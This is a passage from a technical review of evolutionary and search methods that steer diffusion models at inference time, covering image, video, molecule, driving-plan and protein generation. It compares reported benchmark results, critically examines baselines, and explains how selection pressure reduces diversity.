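Stable Diffusion 2.1 with EvoSearch matched images from OpenAI's GPT-4o on the reward using fewer than 5,000 function evaluations, or about 30 seconds on one A800 graphics card. In the first version of the paper, He and colleagues wrote that EvoSearch surpassed GPT-4o, but in the revised version they call the results competitive. The comparison favours EvoSearch because it searched for images that score highly on this reward, while GPT-4o did not.

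The revised paper also gives exact scores on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, another benchmark of prompt-following. The search used each benchmark's own score as its reward:

| Method | GenEval, Stable Diffusion 2.1, budget of 200 samples | DPG-Bench, Flux.1-dev, budget of 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.50 | 83.84 |
| Best-of-N | 0.83 | 90.06 |
| Particle resampling | 0.86 | 89.32 |
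| EvoSearch | 0.92 | 93.51 |

Best-of-N alone achieved 79% of EvoSearch's total gain on GenEval and 64% on DPG-Bench. Selection among independent samples therefore accounted for most of the gain, as it did in the Feynman–Kac steering experiments. EvoSearch still made a substantial difference near the top of the GenEval scale, where it reduced the gap to a perfect score from 0.17 with best-of-N to 0.08.

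### Video results and human judgements

For video, He and colleagues used HunyuanVideo, with 13 billion parameters, and the smaller version of Wan, with 1.3 billion. Both are flow models. The reward was VideoReward, a learned scorer that rates visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. The normalised scores were:

| Test | Best-of-N | Particle resampling | EvoSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
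| Wan 1.3B, VBench prompts | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| HunyuanVideo 13B, VBench prompts | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| HunyuanVideo 13B, VideoGen-Eval prompts | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.24 |

The paper presents these differences as improvements of 23% to 33% over best-of-N and 14% to 21% over particle resampling. The ordering is consistent, but the percentages mean little because the scale's zero is arbitrary, and adding the same constant to every score would change them. In another of the paper's comparisons, the scores are negative. With equal running time, Wan 1.3B with EvoSearch scored −0.15 and the ordinary 14-billion-parameter version of Wan scored −1.24. That gap is large, but again only the smaller model used a search for high VideoReward.

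Human judges saw smaller differences. Professional annotators compared HunyuanVideo outputs for 200 prompts from VideoGen-Eval:

| Overall quality | EvoSearch better | Tie | EvoSearch worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against best-of-N | 51.0% | 9.0% | 40.0% |
| Against particle resampling | 49.5% | 13.5% | 37.0% |

Excluding ties, EvoSearch won 56% of the comparisons with best-of-N and 57% of those with particle resampling. If each prompt received one judgement, neither lead is statistically significant at the 5% level. EvoSearch also led on visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt, but some margins were tiny. For example, on agreement with the prompt, it beat best-of-N in 29.0% of cases and lost in 27.5%. He and colleagues also report more varied outputs and some gains on held-out metrics. The evidence that EvoSearch raises the measured reward is much stronger than the evidence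 that people prefer the results.

### Why the first population matters most

He and colleagues compared ten population schedules on Stable Diffusion 2.1, all with a budget of 7,000 function evaluations and evolution at steps 50 and 40. Their average ImageReward ranged from about 1.25 to 1.45, and most performed similarly. The size of the first population mattered most, and runs that started with few random noises did noticeably worse.

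Two of these schedules differ only in their mix of random and mutated starting noises. Both carry out 100 full runs from starting noise and finish with 50 mutated intermediate states, but one starts with 80 random noises and makes 20 mutated ones, while the other starts with 20 and makes 80. Small first populations do worse, which suggests that mutation is a poor substitute for a broad initial sample. A child at β = 0.3 stays close to its parent, so if none of the first 20 noises is promising, the 80 children are unlikely to be promising either.

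The timing of the second round mattered less. In six further runs it was at step 30, 20 or 10, and average ImageReward varied by less than 0.04. The populations also changed to keep the budget roughly constant, so this test does not perfectly isolate timing. The listed populations imply 7,000 function evaluations for five of the runs and 8,000 for the other.

These findings fit the benchmark results above, where best-of-N accounted for most of the gain. It is sensible to use much of the compute to try random starting noises and the rest to refine the best of them.

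### ChemGuide and rewards from quantum chemistry

*Chemistry-Inspired Diffusion with Non-Differentiable Guidance* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a molecular reward without a usable gradient. The reward is based on GFN2-xTB, a relatively fast, approximate quantum chemistry method that estimates the force on each atom. The forces on a stable molecule are close to zero, so the paper's method, ChemGuide, steers a molecular diffusion model called GeoLDM toward small forces. At each step, ChemGuide scores the molecule implied by the one-step prediction.

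ChemGuide's evolutionary variant adds perturbed copies of the current states every few denoising steps and keeps the best. Unlike EvoSearch, it selects survivors during denoising and doesn't return to the starting noise.

The main version of ChemGuide also perturbs intermediate states, but uses the perturbations to estimate a gradient. It draws a random displacement U for all the atoms and computes the force measure F for two slightly shifted states:

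slope along U ≈ (F(z_t + ζU) − F(z_t − ζU)) / 2ζ

Here z_t is the intermediate state and ζ is about 10⁻⁶. The program multiplies the slope by U to get a rough gradient, then shifts the next denoising step in the direction that reduces the forces. It doesn't consider either perturbed state for selection, because both are practically identical to the original. Shen and colleagues report that this version significantly reduced the forces in generated molecules.

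The gradient version moves atoms but doesn't change their types. Shen and colleagues gave the physical reason that comparing energies to obtain a force makes sense only when the set of atoms stays the same. ChemGuide can therefore relax a strained molecule, but a search for new compounds has to change the atoms as well.

### DEMO and crossover between molecules

Crossover is harder for molecules than for images. Images from the same model are grids of the same size, so each position in one matches the same position in the other. Molecules can have different numbers of atoms, the atoms have no fixed order, and rotating a molecule changes its coordinates even though it is still the same molecule. Swapping the first ten atoms of two molecules would usually break bonds and make atoms collide.

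DEMO, introduced by Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Evolutionary Optimization for 3D Multi-Objective Molecular Generation*, carries out the crossover in noise and lets the diffusion model repair the result:

1. Take two finished parent molecules and move each so that its centre is at the origin.
2. Add noise to both, using the forward process, up to the same noise level t′.
3. Take a random subset of atoms from each and combine the two subsets.
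4. Centre the combined state and denoise it from t′ to a finished molecule.

Mutation uses the same procedure but noises and denoises a single whole parent. The forward process scales down the molecule as it adds noise, so a mutated state has the right amount of noise for its timestep, unlike a mutated state in EvoSearch. A crossover state also has the right amount of noise, but the forward process might never produce its combination of atoms, and the network has to turn it into a plausible molecule.

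If t′ adds too little noise, the network can't repair a crossover and mutation tends to return almost the same molecule, but if it adds too much, the child retains nothing of its parents. Larger molecules need more noise. Molecules with 5 to 30 atoms recovered at about t′ = 150, while those with 100 to 181 atoms needed more than 250. DEMO adjusts t′ during the run. It multiplies the share of chemically valid children by the share of atoms with a permissible number of bonds, and looks for the lowest t′ that keeps this product high.

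Sun and colleagues tested how much the noise matters by omitting it. GeoLDM first converts a molecule into a compressed code, so they could swap parts of two codes and decode the result directly. This mostly produced chemically unreasonable molecules. When they added noise to the same combined codes and then denoised them, far more of the children were reasonable.

#### Hitting a target property

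The first experiments asked for small molecules with a given value of some property. Sun and colleagues ran populations of 32 for 10 generations, using either GeoLDM or another molecular diffusion model, EDM. Both models were unconditional, meaning that their training had not involved the target properties. The table gives the average error for three of the six properties, with energies in millielectronvolts and dipole moments in debyes:

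| Method | Energy gap | Highest occupied orbital | Dipole moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Mol, trained on the property | 297 | 205 | 0.51 |
| MUDM, gradient guidance | 85 | 72 | 0.33 |
| EDM, best of many samples | 174 | 97 | 0.26 |
| EDM with DEMO's operators | 31 | 24 | 0.05 |
| GeoLDM, best of many samples | 144 | 99 | 0.22 |
| GeoLDM with DEMO's operators | 33 | 15 | 0.03 |

The comparison with the best of many samples is the most informative because both methods are allowed the same number of calls to the property predictor. DEMO's errors were about four to seven times smaller in these columns. For polarisability, however, GeoLDM had a slightly higher error with DEMO (0.88) than with plain sampling (0.85). The search selects molecules using the same learned predictors that measure these errors, so the molecules' true errors may be larger.

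#### What crossover and mutation contribute

Unlike He and colleagues, Sun and colleagues tested their operators separately. One set of tasks had two or three competing objectives, and the aim was to find a range of good compromises. The measure was hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of the region in which at least one molecule found by the search is as good or better on both, up to a fixed reference point. For polarisability and energy gap, the results were:

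| Method | EDM | GeoLDM |
|---|---|---|
| Best of many samples | 0.629 | 0.590 |
| Mutation only | 0.545 | 0.568 |
| Crossover only | 0.761 | 0.760 |
| Both | 0.772 | 0.764 |

Mutation alone did worse than plain sampling, and nearly all the gain came from crossover. On several other tasks, removing mutation significantly increased the hypervolume. Covering a range of compromises between objectives requires molecules that differ widely, and combining parts of two parents makes larger changes than perturbing a single parent.

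When the goal was a specific pair of property values, mutation became more useful. For the energy gap and the highest occupied orbital with EDM, the errors were 117 and 122 with mutation only, 250 and 184 with crossover only, and 43 and 48 with both. For polarisability and dipole moment, mutation alone was better than the combination. Once the population is near a target, the small changes made by mutation are more likely to bring it closer, while crossover can move it away. The best mix of the two varies, and these results for molecules may not carry over to images, where EvoSearch uses mutation alone.

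#### Docking and required fragments

Sun and colleagues also searched for molecules that might bind to proteins. The objectives were a simulated binding score, similarity to known drugs and ease of synthesis. They used ten protein pockets and both diffusion models, neither of which was trained on protein data. DEMO's operators, combined with a selection rule that favours structurally different molecules, gave a higher average hypervolume than plain sampling in 19 of the 20 cases. Some gains were large, such as from 0.596 to 0.771 for one pocket with GeoLDM, and others were only a few hundredths. The docking simulation took most of the running time, so counting only calls to the diffusion network would greatly understate how long the search takes.

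The hardest tasks required each molecule to contain two given fragments of seven atoms. DEMO inserts the fragments once, at noise level t′, and then lets all the atoms move. Holding a fragment fixed at every denoising step, as some image-editing methods do with known pixels, produced no stable molecules with either diffusion model, even when only one fragment was required. DEMO also keeps three populations. One explores widely, one contains molecules that are still missing part of a fragment, and one contains only molecules that meet every requirement. Without the first two, it is difficult to get from a molecule with neither fragment to one with both.

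With EDM as the diffusion model and two orbital energies as the objectives, DEMO reached a hypervolume of 0.502. Three conventional evolutionary algorithms with the same crossover and mutation reached 0.278 to 0.294, and plain sampling reached 0.205. When the objectives were dipole moment and heat capacity, DEMO reached 0.060. Only 15% of its molecules met the requirements, and the conventional algorithms found none that did. This kind of search can only find molecules that the diffusion model can complete, and some combinations of fragments and properties seem almost impossible to produce.

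### The claim that diffusion is itself evolution

Zhang, Hartl and colleagues (2025) claim that diffusion models are themselves evolutionary algorithms. Denoising turns a distribution of noise into a distribution of data over many steps, much as evolution changes the distribution of traits in a population over many generations. On this view, the pull toward probable states corresponds to selection, and the random noise in each step to mutation.

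Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into an optimisation method called Diffusion Evolution. It begins with randomly scattered candidates. At each step, every candidate moves toward a weighted average of the population, in which fitter and nearer candidates count for more. This average replaces the trained network's prediction of the clean sample. They compared the method with established evolutionary algorithms on standard mathematical test functions.

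Diffusion Evolution uses the mathematics of denoising to solve optimisation problems and needs no pretrained generator, whereas EvoSearch, ChemGuide and DEMO start with a pretrained generator and add selection by an external reward. If Zhang and colleagues are right, generating images from Stable Diffusion without a reward already counts as evolution, with the training data determining which states are fit. That would not show that also selecting for a reward the model never learned improves the images.

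## Evolving the starting noise or the finished sample

EvoSearch intervenes partway through denoising. A search can instead leave the sampler unchanged. It can evolve only the starting noise, treating everything between noise and reward as a black box, or it can alter finished samples and return them to the population.

A search over starting noise needs a deterministic sampler, or one that reuses the same random numbers, so that each starting noise always produces the same image and reward. With a fully stochastic sampler, a high score would be almost no evidence that the starting noise was good.

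### Why Gaussian noise lies near a sphere

The squared length of a noise array is the sum of the squares of its d numbers. Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). The length is therefore close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is. For Stable Diffusion's 16,384 numbers, this gives the length of 128 mentioned earlier. Almost all starting noises lie in a thin shell of about that radius. An array of zeros has the highest probability density, but so little of the space lies near it that random draws almost never come close.

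A search can easily leave the shell. The average of two independent noises, for example, is only about 91 long. The network receives this average labelled as pure noise with variance 1, but its variance is 0.5, and training included no such input. Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, warn that image quality suffers when a search drifts off the shell, and describe two operations that stay on it.

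In uniform crossover, the child takes each number from the first parent with probability p and otherwise from the second. Each number in the child is still standard Gaussian, because the probability that it is at most z is pΦ(z) + (1 − p)Φ(z) = Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the same probability for a standard Gaussian number. With p = 0.5 and unrelated parents, the child has a correlation of 0.5 with each parent. A mutation in EvoSearch is a much smaller change, leaving a correlation of 0.954.

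The other operation multiplies a fixed noise array by an orthonormal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects the array without changing its length. The search varies an unrestricted matrix A and extracts Q from it using a standard factorisation, the QR decomposition. A full matrix for Stable Diffusion would have 268 million entries, so searching the noise directly is simpler and usually takes less computation.

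Starting noise needs the right length, but an array of that length can look nothing like noise. For example, an array with 1 in every position has a length of exactly 128, and any starting noise on that sphere can be rotated into it. A random rotation would almost never do this, but a search might, because it picks rotations for their reward. In one test by Jajal and colleagues, a search over rotations that rewarded small files ended in nearly blank images, a failure that a later section discusses.

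### A genetic algorithm and two evolution strategies

Jajal and colleagues compared a genetic algorithm, CoSyNE, with two evolution strategies, SNES and PGPE. A genetic algorithm stores a population of noise arrays and makes new ones from selected parents. CoSyNE does this with crossover and small mutations, which have a standard deviation of about 0.1. It apparently doesn't shrink the parent before mutating it, whereas EvoSearch does. One mutation lengthens a typical array from 128 to 128.6, which is within the normal range. Fifteen in a row would lengthen it to 137, far outside that range, unless selection removed the longer arrays.

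An evolution strategy stores a probability distribution instead, usually a Gaussian with a mean m and a variance v. At each step it draws M candidates z_i, scores them as r_i, and moves the mean in the direction

(1/M) Σ r_i (z_i − m) / v

This estimates the slope of the expected reward and requires only the scores. SNES and PGPE refine the rule in different ways and also adapt the variance. After the search, the user can draw any number of new candidates from the distribution, whereas a genetic algorithm ends with a fixed population.

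Jajal and colleagues started the evolution strategy with m at one random starting noise and a small variance, so the early candidates are variations on a single image, while CoSyNE begins with 16 unrelated ones. They found that with the more obvious choice of m = 0 and v = 1, which is the whole distribution of starting noise, a few updates could take the candidates off the shell.

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the 200 DrawBench prompts, and ran 15 search steps with populations of 16. Each cell in the table gives the best score found and the median of the best population. For CLIP and HPSv2, a score of 100 would mean that the text and image embeddings point in the same direction.

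| Method | ImageReward | CLIP | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-240 | 1.41 / 0.38 | 37.1 / 32.9 | 30.1 / 28.2 |
| Zero-order search | 1.46 / 0.97 | 37.6 / 34.5 | 30.4 / 29.0 |
| CoSyNE, noise | 1.61 / 1.38 | 38.8 / 36.5 | 31.0 / 30.0 |
| CoSyNE, rotations | 1.53 / 1.23 | 38.4 / 36.5 | 30.7 / 29.9 |
| SNES, noise | 1.39 / 0.78 | 38.1 / 35.6 | 30.0 / 28.6 |
| PGPE, noise | 1.26 / 0.92 | 37.1 / 34.4 | 29.9 / 29.0 |

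Zero-order search is a form of hill climbing that tries small changes to the best noise so far. CoSyNE beat both zero-order search and best-of-240 on all three rewards, but the two evolution strategies did not beat best-of-240 on ImageReward. This fits the EvoSearch experiments, in which a search did badly when it started from too few unrelated noises.

The comparison with best-of-240 slightly favours CoSyNE, which makes 24 candidates per step and so scores 360 images. If scores for a prompt were roughly normally distributed, increasing best-of-240 to best-of-360 would add about 0.05 to its ImageReward, and CoSyNE would keep most of its lead. But as with EvoSearch, random sampling alone achieves most of the improvement. A typical random image scored no more than about 0.38, so best-of-240 achieved at least 84% of CoSyNE's total gain. CoSyNE's benefit is clearer in the medians because its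 whole population scored highly, although a later section shows that these images were often nearly identical.

Feynman–Kac steering reached 1.46 on ImageReward. Jajal and colleagues gave it 128 particles so that its running time matched CoSyNE's. It called the reward about 5,250 times per prompt, against 360 for CoSyNE, because it scored every particle at 41 denoising steps. At 50 denoising steps per image, CoSyNE would need 18,000 evaluations of the diffusion network, compared with 6,400 for Feynman–Kac steering. CoSyNE therefore has the advantage when the reward takes a lot of compute, but it could lose that advantage when the diffusion network accounts for most of the compute.

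Two other figures in the paper seem to conflict. On a second set of prompts, Open Image Preferences, best-of-240 scores 1.49 in the main results, but best-of-2,500 scores only 1.37 in the table of running times. Drawing more samples for the same prompts cannot lower the expected maximum, and chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop, so the two tables probably differ in their prompts or settings. Some of the experiments used a subset of 60 prompts, which could explain the difference, but Jajal and colleagues don't say whether the running-time table used it. The 1.37 score isn't evidence that best-of-N gets worse with more samples, and it isn't a suitable baseline for scores in the main table.

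The size of the gain also depends on the model. On Open Image Preferences, CoSyNE raised the best ImageReward from 1.49 to 1.69 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 1.72 to 1.82 with Stable Diffusion 3, and only from 1.67 to 1.69 with a version of PixArt-α that generates images in very few steps. CoSyNE stayed ahead in runs of up to 50 search steps with Stable Diffusion 1.5, though it gained little in the later steps. SNES improved more steadily but needed more than 15 steps to overtake zero-order search.

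### Searching only the coarse structure

An evolution strategy for Stable Diffusion has to estimate 16,384 means from a few hundred scores. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of means by searching only the low-frequency part of the noise, which varies slowly across the array. It holds fixed the high-frequency part, which varies from one position to the next.

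The reason is that starting noise has equal power at every frequency and images do not. Most of an image's power is in broad areas of light and colour, and much less is in fine detail. Let P(f) be the average power of clean images at frequency f. In an intermediate state, the image contributes power α_t² P(f) at that frequency and the noise contributes σ_t². Suppose the program slightly changes the starting noise at frequency f:

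1. While the noise is stronger than the image at that frequency, the network treats the change as noise, and it shrinks in proportion to σ_t.
2. Once the image is stronger, the network treats the change as image content, and it grows in proportion to α_t.
3. The switch happens when α_t² P(f) = σ_t². The total gain is the value of σ_t / α_t at that moment, which equals √P(f).

For image data, the power P(f) at frequency f falls roughly as f^(−β), so the effect of a change falls as f^(−β/2). Natural images have β of about 2. Ye and colleagues measured about 1.29 in the compressed codes that SDXL uses, which means a change at 16 times the frequency has about one sixth of the effect. The derivation treats each frequency separately and assumes an ideal denoiser. When Ye and colleagues tested it on SDXL by making changes of equal size in eight frequency bands, the effect on the output still declined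 steadily with frequency, close to the predicted curve.

Spectral Evolution Search (SES) separates the frequencies with a wavelet transform, which divides an array into a small coarse version and several layers of detail. With four levels, the coarse version of SDXL's starting noise has 256 numbers instead of 65,536 at the usual resolution. The program then uses the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a group of coarse arrays from a Gaussian distribution, initially with mean 0 and variance 1.
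2. Add the fixed detail to each, generate the images and score them.
3. Keep the highest scorers found so far, and move the mean and variance of the distribution toward theirs.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then sample from the final distribution.

Because the mean and variance come from the same group of high scorers, new candidates have roughly the same average square as that group. This helps keep them at the right length even though the search starts with a mean of 0.

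With a budget of 200 scored images per prompt, SES obtained these rewards:

| Model and reward | Ordinary sampling | Best-of-200 | SES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, ImageReward | −0.14 | 1.54 | 1.62 |
| SDXL, HPSv2 | 27.34 | 30.86 | 31.45 |
| SDXL, aesthetic score | 5.22 | 6.35 | 6.55 |
| Flux.1-dev, ImageReward | 1.02 | 1.67 | 1.79 |
| Flux.1-dev, aesthetic score | 6.19 | 6.80 | 7.03 |

Best-of-200 accounts for 73% to 95% of the total gain in these rows. SES used a separate search for each reward, so the table doesn't show whether raising one reward also raised the others. With budgets of up to 1,000 images, the aesthetic score levelled off after about 200 images under best-of-N but kept improving under SES.

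The ablations on SDXL help to explain the gain. They all used the aesthetic score and 200 images:

| What the program searched | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|
| 256 low-frequency numbers | 6.49 |
| 4,096 low-frequency numbers | 6.38 |
| 16 low-frequency numbers | 6.29 |
| 256 low-frequency numbers, random search | 6.28 |
| All frequencies | 5.96 |
| High frequencies only | 5.84 |
| A random subspace of the same size as the default | 5.66 |

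The cross-entropy method did much worse on the full noise than plain best-of-200 did in the main comparison. Random search among low frequencies was no better than best-of-200. The gain came from applying the cross-entropy method to the low frequencies, because 200 scores are enough to learn something useful about 256 influential numbers but not about 65,536 numbers that mostly have little effect.

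Zero-order search did worse than best-of-N in these experiments (an ImageReward of 1.31 against 1.54 on SDXL). Jajal and colleagues, however, found it slightly better on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Small local changes evidently don't reliably improve on random draws. The step size and the model probably both affect the result.

Ye and colleagues also cut the running time by about 85% by scoring rough previews, made with a four-step model for SDXL, and using the full sampler only for the final image. The previews don't need accurate scores, because the search uses the scores only to pick the best candidates.

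### Crossover by interpolating the noise

Uniform crossover gives no control over which parent the child resembles more. Interpolation does, but a plain average falls inside the shell. Spherical interpolation moves along an arc between the two parents instead:

child = [sin((1 − λ)θ) a + sin(λθ) b] / sin θ

Here a and b are the parents' noise arrays, θ is the angle between them and λ sets the mix. Independent noise arrays are almost at right angles, so at λ = 0.5 the child is about 0.71a + 0.71b and has about the same length as its parents.

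*Diffusion Crossover* (Kumada, Hiwa and Hiroyasu, 2026) applies this formula to the whole sequence of random numbers behind an image. Its DDPM sampler generates each image from starting noise and 1,000 further arrays of random numbers, all of which the program saves. To make a child, the program interpolates between the parents' starting noises and between their arrays for a chosen number of early steps. It then draws new noise for the remaining steps, which acts as a mutation. Interpolating more steps makes the children more alike and more similar to their parents, so the program gradually increases the number of interpolated steps over the generations.

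Kumada and colleagues trained one model on handwritten 5s and another on pictures of sofas. As λ increased, the children generally moved smoothly from one parent toward the other on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. The researchers then acted as the users, choosing two favourites from ten images in each generation. Thick 5s dominated by the sixth generation and L-shaped sofas by the seventh. The children reliably inherited large shapes, but details such as cushions varied, probably because the interpolation affected only the early steps. Some children of L-shaped sofas were mirror images or U-shaped, so positions in the noise do not correspond simply to positions in the picture. The test had no independent users and no comparison with ordinary sampling, so it shows only that the operation works.

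Interpolation can also combine parents chosen by different rewards. In *Dual-Seed Evolutionary Algorithm for Noise Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Tan, He and colleagues select one starting noise for its CLIPScore and another for its ImageReward. New candidates lie between the two, with a random component that shrinks over four rounds and a correction for the noise vector's length. To mutate a parent, the algorithm denoises it for a few steps with the prompt, then reverses those steps without the prompt, which leaves a trace of the prompt in the noise. It keeps the result only if the scores improve. Tan and colleagues report higher scores than earlier noise-selection methods on several models, but the gains are much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on the older models.

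### Mutating finished driving plans

Diffusion-ES works on finished samples, which in this case are plans for a self-driving car. Yang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-ES*, trained a diffusion model on short trajectories. Each trajectory gives the car's position and heading at 16 moments over the next eight seconds, or 48 numbers in all. The search runs as follows:

1. Generate 128 trajectories and score each one in a simple simulation.
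2. Draw 128 parents with replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(τr), where r is the reward and τ sets the selection pressure.
3. Add a little noise to every parent and denoise it again.
4. Repeat for 20 rounds, reducing the noise from five steps' worth to one, and return the best trajectory.

Adding random numbers directly to a trajectory would produce jerky, implausible driving, but denoising corrects this, as in DEMO. With an ideal network, noising and denoising a sample from the model's distribution gives another sample from that distribution, so this mutation alone does not move the population away from it. Selection moves the population away, and its effect builds up over the rounds. Without mutation, 20 rounds of selection would weight the original samples by exp(20τr).

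Small mutations also need little compute. The model uses 100 denoising steps, so regenerating 128 trajectories from scratch in each of 20 rounds would take 256,000 function evaluations. The mutations take about 7,700, plus 12,800 for the first population. That population can be reused across road scenes, because the scene is not an input to the model and affects only the reward.

On nuPlan, a driving benchmark based on real traffic logs, Diffusion-ES scored 92. PDM-Closed, a hand-designed planner that proposes paths along the current lane, scores them once and picks the best, also scored 92. A diffusion model that planned directly from the road scene scored 50. The result is weak evidence about the value of evolution, because PDM-Closed matched Diffusion-ES with one round of scoring. Yang and colleagues also ran a faster version of Diffusion-ES, with 32 trajectories, ten denoising steps and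 two rounds. It scored 91 and reduced the planning time from 5.85 to 0.50 seconds.

A lane-following task provides better evidence that the mutation helps. Diffusion-ES had an average lane error of 0.61, compared with 2.34 and 3.29 for two standard search methods that perturb trajectories without a diffusion model. The test covered only 14 scenarios, but the difference is large.

The search was most useful for unusual manoeuvres. In eight further tasks, a language model turned a written instruction, such as one to weave through traffic, into a reward. On four of the eight, Diffusion-ES succeeded more often than a version of PDM-Closed that could change lanes. Diffusion-ES did much worse when its diffusion model also took the road scene as an input. That model mostly generated normal driving for the scene, so the search had few unusual trajectories to select.

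### Refining protein structures

*Seek and You Shall Fold* (Sellam, Bojan and colleagues, 2025) adapts this kind of mutation to proteins, where a small change in one place can disrupt the whole structure. The method uses BioEmu, a diffusion model that generates the shapes a protein can take, to search for a structure that agrees with laboratory measurements.

The program runs a finished structure backward through a deterministic sampler to an intermediate state. It then replaces the values for one randomly chosen residue, a single amino acid in the chain, with an alternative at the same noise level, and denoises the whole structure. It does not use crossover, because combining two folds would change too much at once. The program keeps elites and selects other parents by tournament. The noise level falls steadily over the generations. When it was held constant, the mutations remained too disruptive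 for fine adjustments, so the search stopped improving.

The most successful tests used nuclear magnetic resonance data showing which atoms lie close together. The score to minimise was the share of violated distance limits times the average size of a violation. Each search started from a prediction by AlphaFold 3 that was wrong in places:

| Protein | AlphaFold 3 | After the search | Published structure |
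|---|---|---|---|
| 1DEC | 1.066 | 0.118 | 0.128 |
| 2LI3 | 1.100 | 0.0001 | 0.026 |
| 2KKZ | 0.284 | 0.149 | 0.145 |
| 1PQX | 0.141 | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| 3BBG | 0.722 | 0.318 | 0.320 |

Sellam and colleagues also show that the search recovered the published fold for 1DEC and 2LI3. This is stronger evidence than the scores, because the search optimised the scores directly and a structure can score better than the published one without being more accurate.

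A second kind of measurement, the chemical shift, was much less useful. It depends on each atom's surroundings, and a separate program predicts it from a proposed structure. The search made the predicted shifts agree better with the measured ones, but the structures did not move closer to the known ones. Sellam and colleagues attribute this largely to the predictor, which seems to capture too little about the overall structure.

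### Choosing where to search

Evolving the starting noise makes sense when the user wants a different composition, or when the sampler is deterministic or inaccessible. Every new candidate requires a full sampling run, so the method suits fast generators and rewards that justify the computation.

Searching over finished samples works better when there is already a good candidate to improve, such as an AlphaFold prediction or a moving car's previous plan. A mutation that goes back 5 of 100 denoising steps takes a twentieth of the compute of a full run. This saving matters less when the reward comes from a slow simulator, which must still score every child. Small mutations also can't change the overall structure much, so a search that starts with the wrong fold or layout needs to add more noise at first.

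Evolving intermediate states keeps the structure that has already formed and avoids repeating the early steps, but it requires access to the sampler and a mutation suited to the noise level. EvoSearch evolves both starting noise and intermediate states. This combination is a reasonable default for images when the budget allows a broad first population. These recommendations rest mainly on how the methods work, because the experiments differ too much in their models, rewards and budgets to rank the three approaches directly.

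## How selection pressure reduces diversity

Selection copies some candidates and drops others, so on its own it makes the candidates more alike. Mutation adds variety, but often too slowly to replace what selection removes. After diversity collapse, when the candidates are nearly identical, crossover has almost no differences to combine and further rounds gain little. How much this matters depends on which kind of diversity the user needs.

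### Three kinds of diversity

Population diversity is the variety among the candidates in a single run. Two possible measures are the average distance between pairs of candidates and the number of distinct candidates. Diversity across runs is the variety among the outputs of repeated searches on the same prompt with new random numbers. The tilted target often has several modes, which are separate clusters of similar and fairly probable outputs. Mode coverage is good if the search's outputs reach all the clusters in about the right proportions.

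Suppose half of the good images for a prompt show a dog on the left and half show it on the right. In one search, the population always collapses onto a single image, but the starting noise determines which side the dog is on. Population diversity falls to zero, yet ten runs still produce a mix of left and right. In another search, the final population always contains both kinds, but the reward is 0.01 higher for dogs on the left and the program returns only the highest-scoring image. The population stays diverse, but every run returns a dog on the left. Those outputs could still vary in breed, pose and background, so the average distance between them could be large even though none shows a dog on the right.

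Mode coverage is measured against the tilted target, which can be more or less varied than the model's own distribution. In the three-output example, two independent samples from the model match 57% of the time. For samples from the target at α = 1, this falls to 40%, because the tilt takes probability away from the dominant output A. As α approaches zero, the match rate rises to 100%.

### Effective sample size

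Particle resampling draws survivors in proportion to their weights, so if one candidate has most of the weight, most survivors will be copies of it. Statisticians measure the imbalance with the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / (w_1² + w_2² + … + w_N²)

Here w_1 to w_N are the weights, scaled to sum to 1. The ESS is N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single candidate has all the weight. For four candidates with rewards of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, weighted by exp(r/α), it works out as follows:

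| | α = 1 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled weights | 0.16, 0.16, 0.26, 0.43 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.12, 0.85 |
| Effective sample size | 3.35 | 1.35 |
| Expected copies of the best candidate | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Expected number of distinct survivors | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The ESS doesn't measure how many survivors are copies. Ordinary resampling makes all the weights equal again, so the ESS returns to 4 even if the four survivors are identical. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. If 16 candidates have equal weights and the program draws 16 survivors independently, only 10.3 distinct candidates survive on average, although the ESS is 16 before and after. Chance alone eliminates the others. Systematic resampling, which spaces the draws evenly, would keep all 16 in this case.

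### How quickly a tournament winner takes over

The usual measure of selection pressure in tournaments is the takeover time. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) defines it as the expected number of generations before copies of the best candidate fill the population. The standard calculation leaves out mutation and crossover.

Let q be the fraction of the population that are not copies of the best candidate. One of these can win a tournament of size s only if all s entrants are non-copies, so q becomes q^s after one generation and q^(s^t) after t generations. In a population of n, q starts at 1 − 1/n, and takeover is almost complete when it reaches 1/n. Solving for t gives the estimate that Goldberg and Deb published in 1991:

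t ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

For a population of 50 and tournaments of five, the takeover time is (3.91 + 1.36) / 1.61, or about 3.3 generations. The expected number of copies of the best candidate rises from 1 to 4.8 after one generation, 19.8 after two and 46 after three. With tournaments of two, takeover would take 7.6 generations. A larger population gives little protection, since takeover in a population of 500 with tournaments of five would take only 5.0 generations.

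Tournaments use only the order of the scores. As *Feedback Control of Turbulent Shear Flows by Genetic Programming* (2015) points out, a candidate far better than the rest has no better chance of selection than one that is barely better. The leader therefore takes over just as quickly with a lead of 0.001 as with a lead of 1, even if the smaller lead is only noise in the score. Weighted resampling at α = 1 would hardly distinguish candidates 0.001 apart.

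These figures suggest that EvoSearch can finish before takeover. The run described earlier selects only twice, and older candidates can compete again in the second selection. CoSyNE selects at each of its 15 to 50 steps, which is more than enough for takeover unless mutation and crossover prevent it.

### Why the survivors end up with one ancestor

Repeated resampling eventually leaves a population descended from a single starting candidate, even if all the rewards are equal. Each round can eliminate some lines of descent, and later rounds cannot restore them.

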